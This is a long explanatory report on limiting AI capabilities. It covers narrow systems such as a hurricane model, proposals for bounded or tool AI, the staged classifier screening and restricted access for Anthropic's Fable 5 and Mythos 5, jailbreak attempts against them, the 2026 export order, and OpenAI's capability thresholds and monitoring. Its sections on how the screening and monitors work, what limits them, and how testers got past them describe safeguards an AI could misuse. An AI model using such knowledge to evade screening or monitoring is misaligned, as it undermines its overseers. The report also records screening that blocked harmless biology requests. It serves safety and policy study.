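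That would still leave a small file that is very valuable to steal. In the REX experiments, the full and public versions of a model differed only in the extra experts. Qwen3.5 had eight of these per layer, alongside 256 original experts. Putting them back raised the biology score from 32 to 81 percent. If the company had already released the public version, a thief who stole only the extra experts could restore the missing knowledge for everyone who had downloaded it.

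## Building systems that are strong in only one domain

A stolen module is useful to a thief because the rest of the model is a general system that can draw on it. Some researchers and executives would leave out the general core as well and build systems that are powerful in one field and of little use anywhere else. Weather forecasting shows that this can work and that the resulting limit is very hard to break. Mathematics suggests that it would mean giving up some of what general models can do.

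### What keeps a hurricane model narrow

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) introduces a model that forecasts where a tropical cyclone will go, how strong it will get and how far its winds will reach. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain that used to take about a decade. The US National Hurricane Center relied on it in 2025 as Hurricane Melissa headed for Jamaica. The storm looked weak at first, but the model predicted with high confidence that it would strengthen rapidly. According to Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, this helped the center warn the authorities before Melissa went from Category 1 to Category 5.

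The technical supplement to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) lists all of the model's inputs and outputs. The inputs are two snapshots of the world's atmosphere, with temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels, plus a few facts such as where the land is and the time of year. The outputs are the same quantities six hours later, along with rainfall and a set of numbers for each cyclone. The model then uses its own forecast as input for the next step, and a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. Its training data were nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric records and the histories of nearly 5,000 storms, with no prose or computer code.

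This limit is firmer than any in the previous sections. A user can't prompt the model to do anything else, because it neither accepts nor produces text. Google DeepMind has published the weights, which for a language model would let anyone remove the safeguards, but this model has no safeguards to remove. Someone could retrain the network for another purpose, but they would need the data for that purpose, and what the network has learned about air pressure would probably save them little work.

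The model also has no power to act, but that limit depends on the center's forecasters, who compare it with other models and decide what to publish. Dan Brown, who runs operations there, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that single models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that specialists also study live aircraft and satellite data. On average, though, their judgment may not improve the predicted track. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September the model's track forecasts had been more accurate this year than the center's official ones. That resembles the experiments in which people working with a stronger AI did worse than the AI alone. The center could still have good reasons to keep people in charge of warnings, where one bad error can kill many people.

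"Hurricane model" is a slightly misleading name. Ferran Alet, who leads the cyclone work, told AFP that Google has no hurricane-specific model and uses its everyday weather model. The first 500,000 of about 575,000 training steps used only general weather data. Alet and colleagues found that adding storm records slightly improved track forecasts five to seven days ahead and made almost no difference to shorter-range forecasts. So the model learned to predict the paths of hurricanes mostly by learning about weather in general. It is narrow compared with a chatbot, but its domain is much wider than hurricanes.

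### Three properties and their combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that systems strong in only one domain are safer. He breaks artificial general intelligence (AGI) down into autonomy (acting independently), generality (covering many kinds of task and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (being good at cognitive tasks). He thinks people can manage a system that has one or two of these to a high degree. He wants to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, because that combination would let machines replace people wholesale.

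His examples, with the hurricane model added, look roughly like this:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane model | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| Limited personal assistant | High | High | Low |
| Very capable model that takes no action by itself | Low | High | High |
| Full AGI | High | High | High |

Aguirre turns this into a legal proposal in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay. Companies that build or run a system in the bottom row would face strict liability, so they would pay for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless. In some cases their leaders could face criminal charges. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it can reliably be controlled. Caps on computing power would serve as a backstop.

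The scheme gives companies a reason to build narrower products without banning general ones. Its weak point is autonomy, which is much easier to add than the other two properties. Making a weather model general would mean training a different model, but a developer can turn a passive language model into an agent with a program that feeds its answers back to it and connects it to tools. Aguirre describes this "scaffolding" himself. A company could therefore sell a model from the fourth row and leave its customers to move it to the fifth. His proposal would make those customers liable too, since it covers operating a system as well as creating one, but a lawsuit is not much use against someone who is anonymous or bankrupt.

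Aguirre's alternative to AGI, "Tool AI", is also broader than it sounds. He defines it as a combination of narrow AI, general AI at about the level of an average person, and guaranteed control. His examples include advanced coding assistants. The proposal therefore depends heavily on guaranteed control, which nobody yet knows how to provide for general models.

### Uneven abilities, and time to intervene

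*Bounded AI might be viable*, a forum post Mateusz wrote in early 2025 at the research group Convergence Analysis, starts from a similar idea but allows systems to act within their domain. A "Bounded AI" would have a "spiked" profile, very strong in the abilities its job needs and weak in the ones that would make those strengths dangerous. For example, an AI laboratory assistant could read papers, look for drug candidates and run experiments on them, but it would be poor at persuading people and unable to copy itself to another computer.

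Mateusz doesn't expect anyone to measure such a profile exactly, so he adds a second condition. The system's effects must become noticeable before they become unacceptable, and people must then be able to stop it. Put as an inequality:

time to notice + time to stop the system < time until the damage is unacceptable

The hurricane model easily meets this condition, because a forecaster sees each forecast before anyone acts on it. The laboratory assistant would meet it for explosions and spills if, as Mateusz proposes, an outside party approved every experiment in advance. The condition is harder to meet for a drug whose side effects take ten years to appear. People also have to know a domain well to recognise trouble in it, and Mateusz excludes fields where the possible harm is large and understanding is poor. One of these is AI safety research, where many people would most like AI's help.

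He also acknowledges that a narrow domain can be dangerous. In what he calls high-risk domains, the beneficial abilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones. The protein models discussed earlier are narrow, but their developers still worry about viruses.

Some of the profiles he sketches may be impossible to build for this reason. His software engineer, for example, must be good at writing and testing programs but unable to plant vulnerabilities. Anyone who knows how to keep a particular vulnerability out of a program also knows how to put it in. He wants a limit on what the system tends to do, which requires alignment or monitoring.

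As evidence that a model can be strong in one capability and weak in another, Mateusz notes that OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses, and that models in its line did worse than the older GPT-4o on some language tasks. But nobody chose those weaknesses, and Mateusz admits that it isn't clear how long they will last. The strongest current models seem fairly even across domains. Epoch AI's scores for GPT-6 Astra in mathematics and software, for example, differ by only about five months of progress at the recent rate. A developer who wanted a model that is much stronger in one domain would have to build it that way deliberately, and the experiments with filtering and removable modules show how hard that is when two subjects overlap.

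### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft adopted some of this language in November 2025, when its head of AI, Suleyman (2025, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*), announced a new team to build systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on autonomy. He argues that a series of superintelligences for separate fields would be easier to contain than one that keeps improving at everything. Albergotti (2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*) reports that the company would put human control first even at the expense of maximum capability.

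Suleyman's main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, while human doctors reached about 20 percent at best. He calls this a "narrower form" of superintelligence. MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", a program that coordinates general-purpose language models as they query a patient's record and order tests. Those models can also write software and discuss history, so the system is not narrow in the way the hurricane model is. The program around the models restricts them to medicine, and whoever runs it can change that restriction.

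Another of Suleyman's examples is an AI companion that helps everyone learn, act and get things done, which is a very general product. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes the same effort as a plan to build frontier models and catch up in the race to AGI, though Suleyman says he rejects the "narratives" of that race. Both descriptions could be accurate if Microsoft intends to build general models and sell them for particular uses. In that case the company's intentions may be good, but outsiders can't tell from the product whether the limit is holding. Suleyman also concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, and says only coordination among companies and governments can solve this.

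### Whether a narrow skill can be learned alone

Companies might have a technical reason for starting with general models. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether a network can learn a hard skill from examples of that skill alone.

The researchers used an artificial puzzle in which a network receives a string of 64 ones and zeros and must output whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. The input doesn't show which positions count. There were four easy tasks, each with its own four positions, and a hard task that used all 16. The researchers trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. When they mixed in the easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, most of them within 200 million examples.

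The easy tasks help so much because there are far fewer small groups to search through than large ones. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the four small groups doesn't have to find the large one, because it can work out odd or even for each small group and combine the four answers. Michaud and colleagues think something similar may partly explain why general models do so well at specialised work, since a hard skill may depend on simpler ones that appear elsewhere in the training data.

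They also call the puzzle "fairly contrived", and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a library of text. The hurricane model supports both points. It benefited from training on far more than hurricanes, but weather data contained everything it needed. How broad the training must be seems to depend on which data teaches the simpler skills, and for many fields nobody knows which data that is.

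The other way to get a narrow system is to train a general one and cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned two unrelated families of the puzzle. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep, then retrained what was left. Often they could still recover some of the unwanted skill, because the two families shared neurons. They got a cleaner separation by training the network further, before deleting anything, to minimise:

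error on the wanted task + λ × the sum over all neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

The second term adds a penalty for every neuron the network keeps in use, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Neurons that don't help with the wanted task shrink towards zero. Afterwards, the researchers could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

The results were less clear with a real language model. The researchers cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to specialise in the programming language Python. This took less data than training a small model from scratch, or than distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers can make a specialist efficiently. But after retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, so the method had not found a separate set of Python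 neurons. The researchers also didn't test what else the smaller models could still do, so the experiment provides no evidence that the models had lost any dangerous capabilities.

Cutting down a general model also leaves the company with the complete model, which a thief could steal. Removable modules have the same drawback.

### When someone joins the tools together

People have argued about narrow systems since at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed AI that would work out the best action and show it to a person instead of carrying it out. Mateusz summarises the objections. Agents are more useful than tools in many fields, so people will want to build them. If a rule forbids agents, companies will look for products that satisfy its wording but still act like agents. A sufficiently capable system might also make itself more like an agent if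 that helped with its task. Mateusz thinks Bounded AI avoids many of these problems by letting systems act inside a narrow domain, though a company would still earn more from a system that could act in several.

Systems built for one domain face competition from general models. Michaud and colleagues write that the most competent systems in any domain are now general ones, and that most "domain-specific" models are general models with some extra training. Weather forecasting is an exception, but the description fits most office work.

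Specialist systems can make a general model more capable when it uses them as tools. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in which Google's general model Gemini answers questions about places by calling on specialist tools, including WeatherNext, flood forecasts and satellite data. They tested it on open-ended problems, such as assessing a region's exposure to disasters, and scored the answers against plans written by experts. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 3 out of 100 with only basic tools such as web search, 52 with the specialist tools, and 63 with instructions to plan its work first.

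The jump from 3 to 52 gives supporters of narrow AI some support, since it shows how little the general model could do alone. But the whole system is much broader than any of its parts. WeatherNext remains just as limited when the agent uses it, but its limits don't restrict the agent. The agent can also improve while the tools stay the same. With the full set of tools and planning, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on these problems, at lower cost. An agent that analyses maps is hardly alarming, but a developer could connect a general model to a protein designer and laboratory robots in much the same way.

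### The test from mathematics

Many of the benefits people hope for from AI don't require a general agent. Mateusz gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, removes an obstacle in biology, and isn't going to cause a catastrophe by itself. Weather forecasting is another example. In both fields, researchers had decades of careful measurements in a consistent form, wanted an answer in a fixed format, and could check it against observations. Where those conditions hold, a society could refuse to build general agents and still get most of the benefit.

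Mathematics ought to suit narrow systems even better, because a computer can check a formal proof, so a system that did nothing but mathematics could practise indefinitely and always get an accurate mark. Yet Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with Claude, a general model, and another general model, GPT-6 Astra, leads Epoch AI's comparison in mathematics. Anyone relying on narrow systems for the benefits of AI would have waited longer for that proof, perhaps much longer.

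This result counts against the hope that narrow systems can supply nearly everything. A long proof may draw on distant branches of mathematics, on programming and on the ability to organise a large project, and the odd-and-even puzzle suggests how a network could need all of these before it can learn the hardest part. The result doesn't prove that mathematics needs general models. To show that, someone would have to train a mathematics-only system with comparable resources and see it fail, and companies have little reason to try when they can also sell a general model to lawyers and programmers.

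Mathematics does allow a limit on autonomy. A general model could work on a proof inside a sealed computer with access only to a proof checker, and people could trust a theorem that passed the check without trusting the model. In Aguirre's terms, the model would be intelligent and general but have little autonomy. Unlike the hurricane model's limits, though, this one would come from the surrounding computer, and the operator could remove it by connecting the same weights to the internet.

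## Restricting who may use a model: Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026

A developer can also keep a general model's capabilities intact and restrict who can use it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and in June it offered a newer model in two versions, one for everyone and one for vetted organisations. Three days later the US government imposed its own restriction, and Anthropic took both versions offline worldwide.

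### A model for defenders only

Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

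Anthropic let some organisations use the model because it expected other developers to have similar ones soon, and they might be less careful with them. It wanted defenders to start fixing software first. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access at launch, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

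By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part was now checking, reporting and fixing them.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it released a slightly stronger model to everyone and called the safeguards robust enough. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch and may have finished them in that last week.

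### Same weights, different permissions

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, have the same weights. Fable 5 is the public version. Classifiers screen requests and answers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request or answer, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

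Anthropic at first released Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners, without the cybersecurity screening. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry screening but keep the cybersecurity screening. Removable modules would allow similar combinations, but screening leaves every ability in the model's weights.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports how the models did on hacking tests without safeguards, which indicates what the screening withholds from the public:

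| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Make a program crash, with no hints | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Steps completed towards an exploit in Chrome's V8 engine | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Working exploit in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 is fairly close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far behind at turning them into attacks. A Fable 5 user whose request goes to Opus 4.8 therefore mainly loses the ability to build exploits. In the V8 test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs.

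The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also tried an early version of Mythos 5 on a small simulated company network with weak security. The model took over the whole network in six of ten attempts, the same success rate as Mythos Preview. The network had no active defenders, and the institute gave the model a starting point inside it.

Another restriction, on helping to build frontier AI models, was invisible to users at first. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's original description, which said Fable 5 would do this work less effectively instead of switching to another model. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Two days after the launch, it replaced the hidden restriction with a visible switch to Opus. A hidden limit is harder to work around, but customers and outside testers can't tell when it applies.

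### How the restriction works

The provider first checks who is requesting access. According to *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let only approved organisations use the model, and only from one region, Northern Virginia. By October, Anthropic had set up three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work. These checks can establish which organisation holds an account, but not necessarily who is using it or that person's nationality.

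The cybersecurity screening has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. This saves money because the larger screener reads only what the probe flags:

screening cost = cost of the probe + share flagged × cost of the larger screener

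If the larger screener cost 100 times as much to run as the probe and the probe flagged 5 percent of traffic, screening would cost six times as much as the probe alone. Running both on everything would cost 101 times as much. But the larger screener can't catch harmful traffic that the probe misses. If each stage caught 95 percent of the harmful traffic that reached it, the two together would catch only about 90 percent, so the probe has to be very sensitive.

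Some attacks consist of requests that each look harmless, so Anthropic required customers to let it keep all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days so that it could look for patterns across requests. Business customers objected. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic announced in September that these customers would be able to keep the data in their own cloud storage, where their own staff would do any human review by default. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use the model with no data retention. The change protects trade secrets, but it makes Anthropic rely more on customers to police themselves.

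All of these checks fail if someone steals the weights, because the thief can then use Mythos 5 without any screening. Anthropic thought a highly capable state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of obtaining the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were making this a priority.

### Attempts to get past the screening

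A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak works for a particular task, while a universal one works for a class of harmful tasks. Anthropic thinks preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make universal ones so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

The early results were good but not conclusive. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. But the participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind conversations, and it completed 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 percent with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.

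The UK institute made faster progress. Within hours its testers could get answers to single harmful questions, and after about two more days they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They had not reliably completed a long attack by the time Fable 5 launched. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous work by top experts. That is a much weaker guarantee than a model that never learned the skill would provide.

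### Harmless requests that the screening stops

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous. It reported that less than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. Most of those users were almost certainly innocent. Suppose 50,000 of every million sessions triggered a switch, including all 100 that came from attackers. The other 99.8 percent of switched sessions would be harmless.

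The *System Card* also reports much lower figures from a test of sensitive but acceptable requests, where Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent through the API and 0.49 percent in the Claude app. Answers from Opus 4.8 presumably don't count as refusals in this test, so these rates are little help in estimating how often people got the weaker model.

The average also hides large differences between professions. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom, as an example of how medical research can look like work on a poison. An update in August cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design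 still went to an Opus model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

With Fable 5.1 in September, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity screening. Part of the reduction came because Anthropic loosened the limit to let everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them.

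Vetted users did not pay extra, since The Decoder lists both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That is twice the price of Opus 4.8, but less than Mythos Preview, which had cost $25 and $125.

### The order of June 12

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order applied even to foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the government's use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

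Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and complied the same day. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans and the Glasswing partners. Its older models stayed available.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, but that Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of one. It argued that recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

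Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described how researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak bypassed a safeguard but gave no one a new ability. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but others could check it by giving the same task to the models it named.

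Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious such a finding was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first of these.

### Whether an answer is an export

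Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The rule he cited covers military intelligence uses by a defined set of countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order still applied to all foreign nationals, and that the letter did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

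The essay also questions whether using a model counts as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

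The government could reply that foreign laboratories can use distillation to extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude compiled programs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another basis for the controls: a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter was about the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23.

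### How the controls ended

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

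- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

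Anthropic says these combine work it was already doing with new proposals, so it is hard to tell what the company conceded to get the controls lifted. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but raised more false alarms in routine programming.

### What the government never explained

The order, its withdrawal and the stated fear of foreign military intelligence are documented, but the government's evidence is not. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which technical tests supported the order, whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what would persuade the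 department to lift the controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lutnick explained the reversal only briefly. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. "Now" suggests that the risk had fallen since June 12, but the public record doesn't show why. If the concern was Amazon's technique, blocking it in Fable 5 changed little, because weaker models could already do the same work. If the concern was foreign intelligence services, a classifier aimed at one technique would not keep them from opening accounts. The government may have had secret evidence that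 would explain the decision, but without it, outsiders can't judge whether the order reduced any danger, and other companies can't tell what would bring a similar letter.

### A voluntary framework and a request to OpenAI

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the result as a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

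The executive order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, but the June 12 letter imposed one under a different law, on a model that was already on sale. A company that had watched this happen would have good reason to agree to a request, even one it could legally refuse. But one order that lasted less than three weeks and one request are not much evidence of a settled system.

An ordinary licensing system would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal. Constellation Research, in *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, considers the lack of a set process for government approval the most important lesson of the episode. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding details of the voluntary framework. Companies may therefore face some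 of the burdens of licensing without knowing what would satisfy the government.

### What restricted access can achieve

Restricting access works quickly when the developer runs the model on its own or its partners' computers. Anthropic could switch off both versions on the evening it received the order, which no one could have done with weights that people had already downloaded. The developer can also adjust the restriction, and Anthropic loosened it several times as it learned which requests were harmless.

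But restricting who may use a model doesn't remove the model's abilities, and the restriction applies only to one company's models. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models at the level of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. By the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had passed Fable 5 on Epoch AI's overall index. The American government can't recall a Chinese model, and once a developer publishes such a model's weights, no one can recall it.

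The limit also loosens as the abilities that prompted it become common. In June, the government restricted Fable 5 because of a report that someone had got the model to find vulnerabilities. In September, Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 use it to find vulnerabilities. This supports Anthropic's claim that the June finding was minor, and shows that a restriction on a particular skill may not last long.

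Meanwhile, much of the harm from restricting access falls on defenders. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations were in Glasswing by June. The government's order interrupted even their access, and American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, in September, only US organisations could use it, although attackers can target hospitals and power companies in any country.

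Restricted access mainly gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on how quickly they can repair their software. Finding ten thousand flaws helps only if people fix them and users install the fixes. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. The V8 test measured something similar by giving each model a vulnerable version of the program and the patch. Mythos 5 gained the ability to run code of its choice in more than half of the 41 cases.

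## What happens when a capability threshold is reached

Anthropic and the US government worked out the limits on Fable 5 as they went along. Developers set capability thresholds so that they can make such decisions before a strong model exists and before anyone is waiting to sell it. In a safety framework, a developer names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, tests its models against that threshold, and states what it will do when a model reaches it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, first proposed such policies. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached one of their own thresholds, but neither stopped all development.

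### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it is measurable and could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to stop once it has begun.

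Each ability has two levels. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone who has basic training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. It must also have them while it develops a Critical model, because a thief, an employee or the model itself could do harm before release.

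OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the scores pass a preset mark, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or whether experts should look more closely. The group then judges the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members, make the final decision, and can act without the group, though the company's board can reverse their decisions.

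The company that wants to release a model also decides whether to allow the release. Laws in California and the European Union now impose some duties on such companies, and OpenAI has a companion framework for meeting them, but OpenAI still sets its own thresholds.

### How the promise to stop changed

OpenAI's promise about the most dangerous models has changed since OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version:

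| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Hacking; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | For High models, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Condition for further development | Risk of "high" or below after safeguards | For Critical models, a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
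| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws at the Critical level | In all software projects | In many well-protected critical systems |

In a February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) repeated the 2023 limits on release and development. It replaced them two months later.

Under its 2023 scheme, OpenAI planned to run the same tests on a model with and without its safeguards, and to base its decisions on the score with safeguards. A model that had learned to refuse could then move down a risk level even though its dangerous ability was only suppressed. In 2025 OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and began to assess the ability and the safeguards separately.

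OpenAI's promise to stop development became weaker between 2023 and 2025. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could not continue developing a model whose risk was still critical after safeguards. Under the 2025 rule, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, which nobody outside the company has to approve. The 2025 document lists detailed controls for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

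OpenAI also added a clause that allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions restrict when OpenAI can use the clause, but its safeguards still depend partly on what the least careful developer does.

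However, one change made the Critical threshold easier to reach. In 2023, a model could reach it by finding and exploiting flaws in all software, which perhaps no system will ever do. Under the 2025 wording, doing this to many well-protected systems is enough. Both versions also count a model as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

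### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on test results a few days old. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

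OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18, 2026. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its new monitoring worked in stages, much like Anthropic's screening of Fable 5. If the monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

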